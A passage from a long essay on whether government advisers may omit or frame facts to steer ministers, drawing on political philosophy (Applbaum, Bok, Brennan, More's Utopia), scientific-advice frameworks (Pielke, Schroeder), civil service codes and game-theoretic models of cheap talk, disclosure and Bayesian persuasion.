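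But she applied for a job advising the minister, and she could have a duty to do that job honestly even if citizens in general have no duty to obey. Applbaum would limit this duty, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. He rejects an argument he often hears from British civil servants, that people in their role should set aside their own moral objections, and compares it with the outlook of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. A minister's excessive worry about late buses is far too minor to release her from the duty to leave his decisions to him.

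### Principles that survive being known

Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The official's maxim, to leave out a fact whenever the minister would give it too much weight, fails this test for the same reason it fails Breakey's sunlight test. Kant didn't think that passing the test shows a maxim is just, because someone with enough power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

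Rawls's publicity condition requires people to choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone will know what they are. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions, so applying the condition to one briefing note extends it. The extension seems reasonable if many officials filter advice in the same way, because their habit then becomes part of how the country is governed.

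Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) applies the idea directly to officials. A liar must be able to justify the lie to reasonable people in general, including those who take the perspective of the deceived, and not just to her own conscience or a few sympathetic colleagues. For lies told for the public good, Bok requires that citizens could openly debate and accept the practice in advance. Some deception, such as the use of unmarked patrol cars, can meet this requirement, because police can announce the practice and still catch speeding drivers. It is much harder to imagine a legislature authorising officials to leave out whatever they think ministers will misjudge, since every minister would then distrust his briefings.

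De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that publicity requirements settle by definition whether a secret act can be right. One answer starts from what the public needs to judge its government. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, bases the legitimacy of policy choices on the reasons officials give for them. The minister sincerely gives his reasons for the speed limit, but the public never hears the official's reason for hiding the buses, and that reason may have decided the matter.

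One of Brennan's two objections to demanding sincerity concerns Micah Schwartzman's argument for it, which he considers the best. That argument depends on the claim that public deliberation improves political decisions, and Brennan cites a review by Tali Mendelberg that found little or no evidence of the benefits theorists expect. This is a fair objection to Schwartzman, but the evidence concerns citizens discussing politics, so it has little bearing on a minister reading a briefing.

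His second objection starts from the principle that governments must justify coercion to the people they coerce. Brennan argues that this forbids, at most, lying to impose coercion, and leaves politicians free to lie to prevent it. A lower speed limit is a new restriction, so the official could not use this excuse, but a treasury official who hid the crash figures to keep the limit at 50 could. It is hard to believe that the minister has a complaint against only one of them.

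### Lying to bad voters

Brennan's argument is the most direct defence of deceiving people who hold political power. He begins with a murderer who asks where your friends are hiding. Almost everyone agrees that you may lie to him. Brennan then replaces the murderer with wizards who need your help with the words to cast a spell that will make governments adopt harmful policies. Lying still seems fine, even if the wizards mean well but are too stubborn to listen when you tell them the spell is harmful. Finally, he replaces the wizards with voters and the spell with an election. He argues that if voters are about to impose a grave injustice such as racial segregation, a politician may promise to support it, win, and then refuse to carry it out.

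He claims that voters have no special immunity from deception, and that people become liable to it when they are doing, or are about to do, something deeply wrong, unjust or harmful. He adds that lying may still be wrong if an honest method would stop them equally well. He thinks that most voters are well-meaning but ignorant and irrational, and invites readers who doubt his evidence to treat the argument as conditional.

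The official could compare her minister to the wizards, since he means well and, in her view, is about to make a harmful mistake. It would be strange to give a minister an immunity that voters lack. But she does not meet Brennan's conditions. Keeping a speed limit of 50 is an ordinary policy choice, even if a bad one, and she has not tried open argument, whereas Brennan stipulates that the wizards will not listen.

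Brennan's politician also makes the decision herself, and voters can in principle remove her for it, although Brennan thinks they rarely notice broken promises. The official never faces voters. The official's note may also harm bystanders. Brennan admits that lying to bad voters also deceives well-informed ones, whom he compares to a resistance agent standing among SS officers when a householder denies hiding Jews. The lie deceives the agent but does him no harm. But a finance minister who relies on the official's note to set the bus budget will set it too low.

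Brennan responds to the worry that politicians will abuse his theory by arguing that a theory can be true even if people apply it badly. The equations of physics correctly describe where a baseball will land, but a fielder who tried to solve them would never catch it. This is a good defence of the theory, but the official is in the fielder's position. She has to decide what to put in the note, and her judgment may be biased towards road safety.

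### When the policymaker forfeits deference

Brennan's account leaves open many cases between a murderer and a minister with odd priorities. In the chapter "Democratic Legitimacy and Official Discretion", Applbaum asks when officials may pursue their own view of good policy against the wishes of their superiors or most citizens. He rejects both the obedient servant, who never pursues her own view, and the "catch-me-if-you-can entrepreneur", who does whatever she can get away with. He argues that a dissenting official should judge whether a common harm or injustice is at stake, whether the person giving the instruction has legitimate jurisdiction, and whether that person is acting on legitimate reasons. Applbaum matches these conditions to the strategies of persuasion, incentives and deception.

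In the speed-limit case, the minister has jurisdiction, and his reason, wanting buses to run on time, is legitimate. On the most natural reading of these criteria, the official may only try to persuade him. If instead he wanted to keep the limit because a car dealer was paying him, or if the law gave town councils the power to set it, his claim on her loyalty would be much weaker. But other people can check these things, so she could take the matter to the prime minister, the police or a court.

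**An incompetent policymaker.** A minister who struggles with figures needs clearer briefings, which an official can provide openly. A minister who governs by impulse is a harder case. Harvard Magazine's *Legitimate Leadership?* describes Applbaum's later work on such leaders, whom he calls wantons. He compares them to bags of mice, which may seem to move as one thing but are not directed by reason, and he denies that they can govern legitimately. Suppose the minister approves whatever he read last, and the official makes sure it is always her note. This makes his policies steadier, but it also makes him look competent to the people who could replace him. If she told the prime minister what was happening, somebody accountable could deal with it.

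When a minister acts unlawfully, much of the authority objection disappears, because nobody gave the minister the power to break the law. But the official may be wrong about the law, and covert framing would let her settle the question alone. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes a case in which officials challenged their orders openly. Ten US immigration agents sued, saying that their superiors had ordered them not to deport certain immigrants, that the law required them to do so, and that they risked punishment if they disobeyed the orders. Many people would disagree with the agents, but the agents put their claim before a judge who could reject it.

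### Morus and Hythloday

A policymaker can also be competent, act lawfully and be set on doing wrong. This is the situation in Book I of Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), where Morus, a fictional version of More, and a traveller called Raphael Hythloday argue about whether a wise man should advise kings. Thomas More Studies (2023) explains that the name Morus suggests "fool" in Greek and that Hythloday means "skilled in idle talk", so it is risky to treat either as More's mouthpiece. *Thomas More's Utopia* nevertheless reads Morus's side as More's own conviction.

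In The Open Utopia's edition of *Book I of Utopia*, Hythloday imagines speaking at two royal councils. At the first, French ministers are planning conquests, and he advises the king to stay at home and govern his own kingdom. At the second, ministers are looking for money. One suggests pretending to go to war to raise funds, and another wants to revive forgotten laws and collect the fines. Hythloday tells them about the Macarians, whose king swears never to keep more than a thousand pounds of gold. Morus agrees that nobody would listen.

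Morus blames the way the advice is given. He compares the adviser to a philosopher who spoils a comedy by walking on and reciting a tragic speech. He also says that sailors do not abandon a ship in a storm just because they cannot control the winds. In his view, an adviser should work with the part he has and "cast about" for ways to make things as little bad as possible. Other translations render "cast about" as taking an indirect approach.

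This advice could simply mean being tactful. An official who knows that the minister will refuse a national limit might propose a trial in one town and openly tell him why. Hythloday suspects that Morus wants more than tact. He replies that he does not know whether a philosopher can lie, but that he himself cannot. He also thinks that the indirect approach corrupts the adviser. At court, he says, an adviser has to approve openly of wicked plans, because a man who praises them coldly will be taken for a spy or even a traitor. His companions will corrupt him long before he improves them, and even if he stays innocent, he will share the blame.

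Much of this applies to honest advisers too, and it is most convincing about courts as bad as the ones Hythloday invents. It counts more strongly against covert framing because one concealment tends to require another. Once the official has left out the late buses, she cannot easily mention them in her next note. If a second town reports delays, she has to leave those out as well or explain why she hid the first. Even if she meant to deceive the minister only once, she has to manage what he knows about buses for as long as she works for him.

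### Argument, dissent, refusal and resignation

More himself entered royal service and rose to be Lord Chancellor. He resigned in 1532, and Henry VIII had him executed in 1535 after he refused to accept the king as head of the Church in England. Few advisers suffer so much for disagreeing openly, but every open method has some drawback and can fail.

| Method | What the official does | When it fails |
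|---|---|---|
| Argument | Reports the late buses and explains why they should not decide the matter | The minister won't listen, or there is no time |
| Recorded dissent | Carries out the decision but puts her objection on file | The harm will happen before anyone reads the file |
| Refusal | Declines to do the work and says why | Somebody else will do it |
| Resignation | Leaves, and explains why if she is free to | Nobody takes notice, or a more compliant person replaces her |

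All four leave the minister knowing where the official stands, so he can answer, overrule or replace her. Refusal can be valuable even when it fails. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking the Watergate tapes. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and a third official dismissed Cox. Applbaum concludes that, on plausible assumptions, obeying Nixon violated political liberties in a way nothing could justify. The two refusals did not save Cox's job, but they helped the public see what the president had done.

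Some officials who have resigned over policy are skeptical of resigning. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) reports interviews with US officials who had quit over policy on the war in Bosnia. They mostly advised officials who opposed the new Trump administration to stay as long as they could and keep destructive policies from taking effect. Kenney, the first State Department official to resign over Bosnia, said that nobody listens to people who leave, and recommended being obstructive. This is good evidence that officials can lose influence by resigning, but it doesn't show that obstruction would have changed policy on Bosnia. Steve Walker, writing for the American Foreign Service Association, is cautious about resignation for a different reason. He argues that disagreeing with a policy may not be enough to justify resigning.

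Shinar (2013) argues in *Dissenting from Within* that officials' resistance to the laws and policies they carry out is pervasive and unavoidable. If he is right, telling officials never to resist will not work, and governments have a strong reason to make open dissent safer. An official who can record an objection without ruining her career has less excuse for hiding it.

### When an emergency removes the alternatives

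In a hypothetical case, a minister furious after an attack on a colleague is about to order the police to fire on a crowd. An official has argued with him and failed to change his mind. She can't reach the prime minister, the police commander will obey, and someone else will pass on the order if she refuses to. She reads the minister four reports that describe the crowd as peaceful and leaves out a fifth that mentions thrown bottles, and he decides not to give the order.

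It is hard to see what complaint the minister has. His autonomy does not include deciding whether the people in the crowd live, and no plausible view of his authority permits a massacre. The publicity test gives a less clear answer. Kant used his version to condemn rebellion even against tyrants, arguing that rebels could not announce their principle in advance without defeating it. He might condemn the official too, because ministers who knew that officials did this would stop trusting reports about crowds. Bok's version seems more lenient, since reasonable citizens could agree beforehand that an official may deceive a minister to prevent a massacre. Bok's answer is better here, because saving the people in a crowd matters far more than keeping a few ministers' trust in such reports.

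The official has an excuse because the harm is severe, unjust and about to happen, and no open method would stop it. The speed limit case does not meet these conditions. She can explain the delays this week, put her objection on file, and try again next month. A critic could reply that, at 40 deaths a year, more than three people die for each month she waits, and that following the proper procedure does not make their deaths less serious. This is the hardest objection for anyone who rejects covert framing on principle. But decisions about hospitals, housing and pollution also lead to deaths, and if every such decision counted as an emergency, ministers would decide only what their advisers allowed them to.

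An emergency is also temporary, so the official should say what she left out once it is over. Applbaum draws partly on accounts of civil disobedience, in which people usually break the law openly and accept the penalty. The official could not be open while the minister was deciding, but she no longer needs the secret once the crowd has gone home. If the minister is likely to punish her for disclosing it, she can tell a court or a legislative committee instead.

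## What professional roles and codes require of advisers

When no emergency excuses deception, an official must not deceive the minister, but that rule doesn't settle what to put in her note to him. She still has to choose which facts come first, how to group them and which options to offer. To guide these choices, some writers on scientific advice have described the roles an adviser can take, and others have proposed a standard for the presentation itself. Governments have also written codes that bind their own advisers.

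### Pielke's four roles

Pielke describes four roles for experts in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. His book *The Honest Broker* (2007) illustrates them with a diner choosing a restaurant, as Roussos recounts in *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023). A pure scientist provides research, perhaps on the fundamentals of nutrition, and stays out of the decision. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is, without telling the diner what to prefer. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one restaurant, or perhaps to Thai food. An honest broker of policy alternatives describes all the relevant restaurants and lets the diner choose, much as a travel website does.

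Pielke thinks a healthy system needs people in all four roles. Arbiters are most useful when people agree on values and know roughly what each option would do. When people disagree on values or the effects are highly uncertain, governments need advocates and honest brokers.

He considers advocacy fundamental to democracy but objects to stealth issue advocacy, where the advocate poses as a pure scientist or an arbiter. He calls it the fastest route to "pathologically politicizing science". The speed limit example shows how this could happen. If the official openly recommends 30, the minister can ask for her reasons and look for counterarguments. If the official instead claims that the crash figures settle the matter, anyone who cares more about buses has to dispute the figures, and a disagreement about priorities becomes one about statistics. The next minister then has less reason to trust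 crash figures from anybody.

In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review of Pielke's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bruce Smith says Pielke need not worry, because policymakers assume that everyone has an interest and aren't troubled by it. He recalls a 2003 meeting where he asked two staff directors of a congressional science committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they turned to most for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist and said that lobbyists present both sides fairly because inaccurate information would ruin their reputations.

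The story is good evidence that someone with a known interest can give useful advice, though it is one remark by two people. Pielke would agree that they can. The story is weaker evidence that stealth advocacy is acceptable, because a lobbyist's interest is known and a committee can ask the lobbyist on the other side. The staff directors also relied on being able to catch a lobbyist who misinformed them, and a missing fact is much harder to catch than a false one.

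General suspicion wouldn't help the minister much either. He may assume the official wants something, but unless he knows what, he can't tell whether to look for omitted facts about buses or about crashes. If he discounts every note equally, he also loses good advice from honest officials.

Smith is more persuasive when he calls the honest broker a unicorn, because everyone in Washington has interests and prior values. Pielke concedes that one person can rarely play the part and recommends committees. But Smith points out that the IPCC is the kind of broad committee Pielke has in mind, and Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy. If even a broad committee can engage in stealth advocacy, it would help to have a standard for advice that applies regardless of the adviser's motives.

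### Schroeder's standard for a presentation

Schroeder looked for such a standard in existing codes of scientific ethics and found very little. The codes require honesty and clarity, which both versions of the disease ranking satisfy. Some also require scientists to follow the norms of their discipline, but those norms often permit several presentations. Requirements of openness are too vague to help, since the disease researchers could answer any complaint by pointing to their online data and a sentence in their methods section, though few ministers would look at either. Requirements of objectivity are no clearer, because the codes do not specify which of the word's many meanings is meant.

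Under what Schroeder calls the laissez-faire model, scientists who are honest and clear may present their results as they like. Its defenders can argue that truth emerges when each side makes its strongest case, as in a court, or that scientists have a right to political speech. Schroeder rejects the model because it gives scientists an influence that others may be unable to detect.

Schroeder's alternative is the informed decision-making framework, which he borrows from medicine. A patient has the right to decide about her treatment, but her doctor has the knowledge and can't pass on all of it. Because she must largely trust the doctor, medical ethics requires the doctor to help her make an informed decision based on her own values. Policymakers depend on scientists in much the same way, so Schroeder concludes that scientists have a prima facie duty (one that stronger considerations can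 override) to present results in whatever way best promotes informed decisions.

Kevin Elliott developed an earlier version of this idea in a 2006 article and a 2011 book, using the medical term "informed consent". Schroeder drops the word "consent" because a minister who reads a report usually isn't consenting to anything. He also thinks earlier writers had not shown that the idea would change what scientists do.

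Under the framework, an adviser should start from the reader's values. A doctor should tell a patient in a "meat is murder" T-shirt that a pill contains gelatin, but probably needn't mention it to one who is eating a ham sandwich. If policymakers care about equality between men and women, scientists should break down their results by sex. Two scientists with the same evidence and the same reader should therefore produce roughly the same report, whatever they personally want. The official, even if she thinks the late buses are trivial, has to mention them because the minister cares about them.

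Schroeder's four case studies show that the framework also conflicts with normal scientific practice:

- Scientists should report changes in risk in absolute terms. He accepts that saying a risk has "doubled" may startle people into decisions that are good for them, but he ranks that benefit below informed choice.
- The IPCC should have given its best guess about sliding ice sheets and labelled it subjective and highly uncertain. Failing that, it should have dropped the upper figure and written that the sea would rise by "at least 0.18" metres.
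- Health economists should adjust quality-adjusted life-years, their usual measure of a treatment's benefit, for how equally a programme spreads health. They rarely do, because they disagree about how to measure inequality. But a minister who cares about equality usually can't make the adjustment himself, because he lacks the detailed data.
- Epidemiologists should not present all cancers as a single category, as many studies do, although a separate group for smoking-related cancers might be even better than ranking each site.

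An omission should be judged by whether it helps readers decide by their own values. In the IPCC case, leaving out the upper figure would make the table less complete but more useful to a coastal town. Leaving out the buses makes it harder for readers to decide by their own values.

Schroeder accepts that his framework would constrain some scientists who enter a field to change society. He quotes two conservation biologists who regard advocacy for biodiversity as part of their science. Under his rule, they might have to give a project's economic benefits more space than its ecological damage if those benefits are what policymakers and the public care about. A researcher on sexual violence might have to use a narrower definition of assault than she thinks right. Schroeder replies that societies already restrict the political advocacy of judges, military officers and lawyers, and that restricting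 scientists' advocacy would help the public govern itself. The rule would apply only when scientists speak as scientists, so they could still join rallies and write opinion pieces.

This seems a reasonable sacrifice to ask of a scientist who is briefing a minister. The sacrifice is greater for one whose only influence is through her published research, and Schroeder leaves open how far the rule should extend beyond work addressed to policymakers. He also sets aside cases where a scientist announces that she is acting as an advocate. A civil servant can't escape her duties by making such an announcement, but she can state a preference after presenting the evidence.

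### Where the comparison with patients fails

The most obvious difference is that ministers, unlike patients, decide for other people. Schroeder therefore broadens the values that count to include those of other policymakers and the public. When an adviser can't serve every view, she should favour the more common ones, perhaps with extra weight for the views of people who have been excluded from politics. He also limits the duty to politically legitimate values. An economist who loves opera shouldn't slant her figures against a jazz festival that the public wants, but an epidemiologist needn't arrange his data to help policymakers pursue racist aims.

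Schroeder admits that the resulting principle is unfinished, because it doesn't settle whom an adviser should write for when the minister's values differ from the public's. For example, most voters might accept late buses to save 40 lives when the minister would not. In a short note, the official could solve this by including the facts that matter to both, but would still have to decide which to put first. A report for many readers is harder to write, since a finance minister and a mayor may face different decisions. Ideally, Schroeder would give each a separate report.

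Doctors can also question the people they advise, which many other advisers can't do. If a patient refuses a flu vaccine because she believes flu is "no more serious than a cold", her doctor should try to correct that false belief. If another patient says she doesn't mind pain, the doctor should check that she means it before leaving out the advice on pain relief. A scientific panel writing for dozens of governments can't check in this way and has to guess what those governments value.

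Schroeder's principle refers to "considered and informed" values, which could give a manipulative adviser an excuse. The official might claim that the minister's worry about buses is a whim and that his considered values favour the lower limit. But a doctor finds out whether a preference is a whim by talking to the patient. The official would likewise have to tell the minister about the buses, explain why she thinks the delays will pass, and see whether he still objects.

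### Alarms, problems and options

Advisers often influence a decision before they have any results to present. Roussos uses a decision table to show what is missing from a common ideal in which scientists supply neutral information and policymakers supply the values. The table's rows are options, its columns are possible states of the world, and each cell gives a consequence. Discussions of neutrality tend to treat scientists as supplying the columns and their probabilities, but in practice scientists also help decide what the table is about and which options it includes.

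A climate scientist who warns a government about warming has to judge both that it will happen and that it will be harmful. Roussos sees little threat to democracy in urging politicians to pay attention to a problem, which is quite different from telling them to adopt a carbon tax. But scientists with different values will raise different alarms, and they can't work out which ones to raise just by being honest about their results.

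How advisers define a problem can affect which harms are counted. Suppose water scientists describe a flood risk as a danger to people and property in a village, and the government considers diverting the water onto nearby fields. Because the scientists defined the problem by harm to the village, nobody may have counted the crops and livestock, even though every statement in the report could be true. Roussos recommends adding people and harms that the first description missed, and notes that a specialist who knows the local farmers may be the only person present who can speak for them.

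**Formulating options.** In February 2020, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) discussed restricting travel and movement to slow the spread of COVID-19. The minutes describe the restrictions as "draconian", and Roussos argues that this judgment kept them out of early consideration. The scientists also predicted that the public wouldn't tolerate the restrictions, though almost all of SAGE's members were epidemiologists, doctors or biomedical scientists, and so not obviously well placed to predict this. The UK began closing schools in mid-March and went into lockdown soon after.

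Roussos suspects that the scientists recoiled from what China had done in Wuhan and didn't notice that they were making a moral judgment. He calls this "subconscious Issue Advocacy". The minutes can't show what anyone felt, so this remains a guess. But if he is right, the ministers lost an option much as they would have if someone had deliberately left it off the list.

He generally advises following Pielke's honest broker and widening the range of options, but he acknowledges that nobody can list every option. Advisers have to drop some as too expensive or impractical, and those judgments also involve values. Too many options and side effects can overwhelm the person deciding. As a workable compromise, the adviser can name the main options she dropped and give her reasons. If SAGE had told ministers that it had set aside travel restrictions because it thought the public would refuse them,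 the ministers could have asked somebody else whether that was true.

### Three binding codes

Civil servants and intelligence analysts have more specific duties than scientists in general. The UK Government's *The Civil Service code* (2015) forms part of a civil servant's contract. In Australia, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Values* (2024), the law requires advice that is "frank, honest, timely and based on the best available evidence". The commissioner's binding directions repeat that wording (Australian Public Service Commission, 2022). A longer guide, written under earlier directions, explains what this requirement means in practice (Australian Public Service Commission, 2021). The US standard for intelligence analysts is *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also known as ICD 203.

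| | UK civil servants | Australian public servants | US intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Must not ignore "inconvenient facts or relevant considerations" | Must not withhold important facts or bad news | Should acknowledge significant information for and against a judgment |
| Alternatives | Must present the options accurately | Should develop robust and innovative options | Should assess plausible alternative hypotheses |
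| Uncertainty | No specific rule | Must use the best available evidence | Should state how likely an event is, how confident they are, and why |
| Own preference | Must not let personal political views determine advice | May support options with "persuasive argument" | Must not let a policy preference influence judgments |

Leaving out the buses breaches the UK code, since they are an inconvenient fact, and the code also forbids officials to "deceive or knowingly mislead ministers". It conflicts with the Australian guide too if the delays count as important, which the official would deny. Neither text specifies whose view of importance counts, but a sensible answer from Schroeder's framework is the minister's and the public's.

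The rules are weaker on the subtler techniques. None of the three texts mentions loss wording, flattering baselines or the grouping of figures, so a UK official who uses them breaks the code only if she knowingly misleads somebody or presents the facts inaccurately. The American directive is much stricter about certainty. It assigns each term a range of probabilities: "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Analysts must not state their confidence in a judgment and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. They should also state the assumptions that a conclusion depends on and explain any change from earlier assessments.

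The American rule on alternatives, however, concerns explanations and forecasts. An analyst has to consider whether troops near a border are there to invade or to train, but someone else sets out the president's policy options. Analysts can therefore keep policy preferences out of their work more easily than civil servants whose job includes making recommendations.

In the UK, ministers appoint special advisers for political help. These advisers are exempt from the requirements of objectivity and impartiality, but they must still be honest. This partly settles what a political adviser with well-known causes of her own may do. She may argue for one side but may not knowingly mislead her minister about what she has left out.

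Enforcement also differs. A UK official who sees a colleague breach the code should report it to a manager or a nominated officer, and can take the matter to the Civil Service Commission, but this depends on somebody noticing the breach. US intelligence agencies have an ombuds who hears complaints about bias and politicisation, and they must also review their products regularly against the standards. Regular review is more likely to find unintended slant, because nobody has to suspect an analyst first.

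### The minister's note, rewritten

The official's original note, with some invented figures added, might read:

> Keeping the present limit causes 40 deaths a year. Road deaths in towns have risen by 20% since 2021. You have three options:
>
> 1. Do nothing.
> 2. Ban private cars from every town centre.
> 3. Lower the limit to 30. No department would pay more than €12 million, and deaths fell in the town that tried it.
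>
> The choice is yours.

A version that meets the standards could read:

> About 600 people a year die on roads in towns. This is 20% more than in 2021, the safest year on record, but close to the ten-year average. A limit of 30 in all towns is very likely (80–95%) to reduce deaths. Our best estimate is a fall from 600 to 560, a difference of 40, but the difference could be as small as 5 or as large as 75. We have low confidence in the estimate because only one town has tried the limit.
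>
> Buses in that town ran about six minutes late for the first four months. I think a new timetable would fix this, but nobody has tested one.
>
> 1. Keep the limit at 50. This costs nothing and causes no new bus delays. Deaths would probably stay near 600.
> 2. Lower it to 30 near schools and shops only. This would cost €15 million and prevent perhaps 15 deaths a year, with little effect on buses.
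> 3. Try it in five more towns for a year, with new timetables. This would cost €5 million and show whether the delays last, but most towns would wait another year for any benefit.
> 4. Lower it to 30 in all towns. This would cost €48 million across four budgets and prevent about 40 deaths a year. Buses may run late at first.
>
> I left out a ban on private cars in town centres because it would need a new law. I can assess it if you wish.
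>
> I recommend option 4 because I put preventing deaths above some months of late buses. If punctual buses matter more to you, option 3 may suit you better.

The new note is several times longer but still fits on a page. It gives the number of deaths with and without the change, so the official didn't have to choose between "costs 40 lives" and "saves 40 lives". She still had to decide to put deaths before buses, and another adviser might have picked a different second option. But the minister can see what she wants and why, and he has the facts he needs to disagree.

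An American intelligence analyst would have to leave out the recommendation. A British civil servant may include it, but if the minister reads about the buses and keeps the limit at 50, the code forbids her to frustrate his decision by refusing to carry it out.

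## What formal models of advice predict

The official who left out the late buses was counting on the minister to take her note at face value. The calculation of when covert framing is worthwhile relied on a similar assumption, that its success rate was fixed. But if officials often steer ministers, ministers will learn to expect it and read notes differently, and officials will then write them differently. Economists and political scientists study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of habits in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

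### Advice that nobody can check

An official can call a danger "serious" without penalty, and the minister can't prove her wrong. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of the model's main theorem but confirmed the theorem itself.

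In the simplest version, the state of the world is a number, *t*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows *t*. The policymaker chooses a decision, *y*, and wants it to equal *t*, so his loss is (*y* − *t*)². The adviser's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², which means she always wants a decision higher than his ideal by *b*. The policymaker knows *b*.

Suppose the minister has to decide how much of a €100 million fund to spend on road safety. Here *t* is the share he would spend if he knew everything the official knows. Let *b* be 0.05, so that she always wants €5 million more than he would. Even this small disagreement stops her from giving him an exact figure that he can trust. If he believed her figures, she would add €5 million to each one, and if he learned to subtract €5 million, she would add €10 million. She also wouldn't tell him that she simply likes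 spending. The example in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the model is a presidential adviser who favours military intervention and says only that this particular conflict is very serious.

The official can still send rough messages that the minister can believe. She divides the range into intervals and tells him which one contains *t*, and he spends the amount at its midpoint. For this to be an equilibrium, she must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages when *t* falls exactly on a cut-off. Her preferred decision at that point, the cut-off plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals. This requires each interval to be 4*b*, or 0.2, wider than the one below it.

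With three intervals, the widths are *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. They have to add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13 and the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals would need 4*w* + 1.2 = 1, which would make *w* negative, so she can credibly send at most three different messages. "Low" means that the minister's ideal is below €13 million, and he spends about €7 million. "Medium" means €13 million to €47 million, and he spends €30 million. "High" means above €47 million, and he spends about €73 million.

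Rough messages are credible because exaggerating would lead to more spending than the official wants. If the minister's ideal is €10 million, she would like him to spend €15 million. Saying "medium" would get her €30 million, so she does better to say "low" and get €7 million. "High" is the vaguest message because the minister knows she wants more spending than he does, so her claims of great need are the hardest to believe. If *b* were 0.25 or more, she couldn't credibly tell him anything.

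Three messages are also the best case. There is always another equilibrium, in which the adviser's message doesn't depend on what she knows and the policymaker ignores it. Sobel (2007) calls this "babbling" in *Signaling Games*.

The model makes it possible to compare average losses under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Minister's loss | Official's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.086 |
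| Three messages | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Official makes the decision | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Official reports *t* exactly and the minister believes her | 0 | 0.0025 |

The official wants almost the same thing as the minister. Her advice still loses precision, because he knows that she would be tempted to shade any exact figure and she can't show that she hasn't. Her own loss is about seven times as large as it would be if she could commit to telling the truth.

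If the minister naively believed the adviser's exact figures and she secretly added €5 million to them, the result would be the same as if she had made the decision herself. His loss would be only 0.0025. So a single successful deception does little harm in this model, and most of the damage comes from ministers expecting deception. This gives some support to Christiano's rule that a person should choose as though everyone will know what kind of person makes that choice.

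The model does assume that the minister is choosing a point on a single line. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown. They find an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly the outcome she would have chosen with full authority. Many government decisions look more like these than like choosing a number between 0 and 1, so expecting to be steered may protect ministers less than the simpler model suggests.

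### Facts that a minister can check

The late buses are a different kind of information because, if the town recorded its bus times, the official could hide the figures but would find it hard to fake them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. In Milgrom's model, all the information comes out.

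Suppose average delays in the trial town could be anything from 0 to 10 minutes, each equally likely, and the minister knows the official has the figure. If she says nothing, he might assume a delay of 5 minutes. But then she would show him any figure below 5, so her silence would mean the delay was between 5 and 10, and he should assume 7.5. An official with a delay of 6 minutes would now rather reveal it, so silence would imply an even longer delay. This reasoning, which economists call unravelling, continues until he takes silence to mean 10 minutes and she gains nothing by hiding any figure.

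Unravelling can fail when the minister doesn't know whether the official has the figure, because her silence may mean that nobody measured the buses. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, credit an important early version of this point to a 1994 paper by Shin. If there is a 50% chance that she has the figure, then in equilibrium she reveals any delay below about 5.9 minutes and hides anything longer, and a minister who hears nothing assumes 5.9. A delay of 9 minutes then hurts her case no more than one of 6. If there is a 90% chance that she has the figure, she can hide only delays above about 7.6 minutes.

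Leaving out the buses works roughly this way in practice. The minister doesn't know there was anything to measure, so the official's silence doesn't make him suspicious. He could fix this by asking whether anybody had recorded bus times, since the official would then have to tell him or lie. A public list of everything a trial measured would do much the same for a minister who has no time to ask.

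A note that includes some bad news may still be dishonest. Denisenko and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Dziuda that experts whose preferences the decision-maker doesn't know never disclose everything, but offer points on both sides to look like honest experts. Some of the lobbyists whom the congressional staff directors praised for presenting both sides fairly may have been doing this.

The official could also avoid learning facts she would want to hide. In Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, the adviser chooses how much to find out before she gives cheap-talk advice. According to Denisenko and colleagues, when more precise information costs more, she never acquires information that she would conceal. In the speed limit case, the official would design the trial without measuring the buses. This would be hard to catch under a code that forbids withholding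 facts, because she would have no bus data to withhold.

### Designing the evaluation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much an adviser can gain by choosing what to investigate if she must report the results honestly. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the numbers apply equally well to a policy.

Suppose that a minister thinks a new driver-training programme has a 30% chance of working. He will adopt it if he thinks the chance is at least 50%, so without more evidence he will say no. The official wants him to adopt it whether or not it works. If she commissions an evaluation that always gives the right answer, he will adopt it 30% of the time. Instead, she designs a lenient one. It might run for only three months, so that every programme that works passes, but so do some whose effects soon fade. For 100 programmes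 like this one, the best design for her gives these results:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The programme works (30) | 30 | 0 |
| It doesn't work (70) | 30 | 40 |

A programme that passes has a 50% chance of working, which is just enough for the minister to adopt it. He therefore adopts 60 of the 100 programmes, and half of those don't work.

This is surprising because the minister knows exactly how the official designed the evaluation and why, and he reasons correctly at every step. The official can't hide a bad result, and if she let even one more bad programme pass, the chance that a passing programme is good would drop below 50% and he would reject them all. She steers him openly, so this isn't covert framing. Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work on the model, describes its decision-makers as people who understand how the information is generated.

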